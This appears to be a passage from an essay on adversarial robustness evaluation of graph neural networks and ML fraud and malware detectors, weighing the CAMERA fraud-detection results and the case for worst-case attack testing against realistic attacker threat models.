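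Public datasets of real users have the same ambiguity. *CAMERA* (2026) tested detectors that look for fraud without labelled examples, using data from Reddit, Instagram, Amazon and Yelp. Its own method was the best on most of these datasets but scored only 58% to 65% on a measure where guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%. Methods that prune edges between dissimilar nodes did well on Reddit and poorly on Instagram, so fraudsters may hide in different ways on different sites. The paper attributes the low scores to fraudsters who write text that looks normal. The results show that fraud is hard to detect, but these users may never have known or cared that a graph model would process their posts.

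It is also unclear how many of the models in graph benchmarks are used in practice. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* observes that the top architectures on public leaderboards are seldom deployed. A success rate against a two-layer GCN on Cora may therefore be a poor guide to a payment company's risk, even if fraudsters started using gradient-based attacks.

### The case for worst-case tests

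Worst-case tests are useful despite the complaint that real attackers don't behave like the ones in experiments, because the tests measure how badly a model can be made to fail and aren't meant to predict what criminals will do. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say that it is appropriate for researchers to assume perfect knowledge, while companies with limited budgets may reasonably deal with common threats first.

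Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that any attack gives an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy, while a mathematical guarantee, where one exists, gives a lower bound. Testing only with known attacks would leave the upper bound too high, as it did for the defenses the researchers broke.

A gradient-based attack can also stand in for attacks that don't use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. The paper assumes that this attacker searches in much the same way as its own gradient-based attack, but picks candidates at random instead of using the gradient to find promising ones. If that is right, the gradient mainly saves time, and a patient attacker may be able to find the same weaknesses without it.

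This reply works only for attackers whose changes the test allows. Evtimov and colleagues point out that most of the relevant attackers can't make the tiny pixel changes that researchers usually study, and aren't limited to tiny changes either. A guarantee against small changes to every pixel doesn't cover a phisher who removes the logo. Similarly, a GNN that withstands the worst possible change of five edges may still fail against someone who opens 100 accounts, even if that person guesses which links to make.
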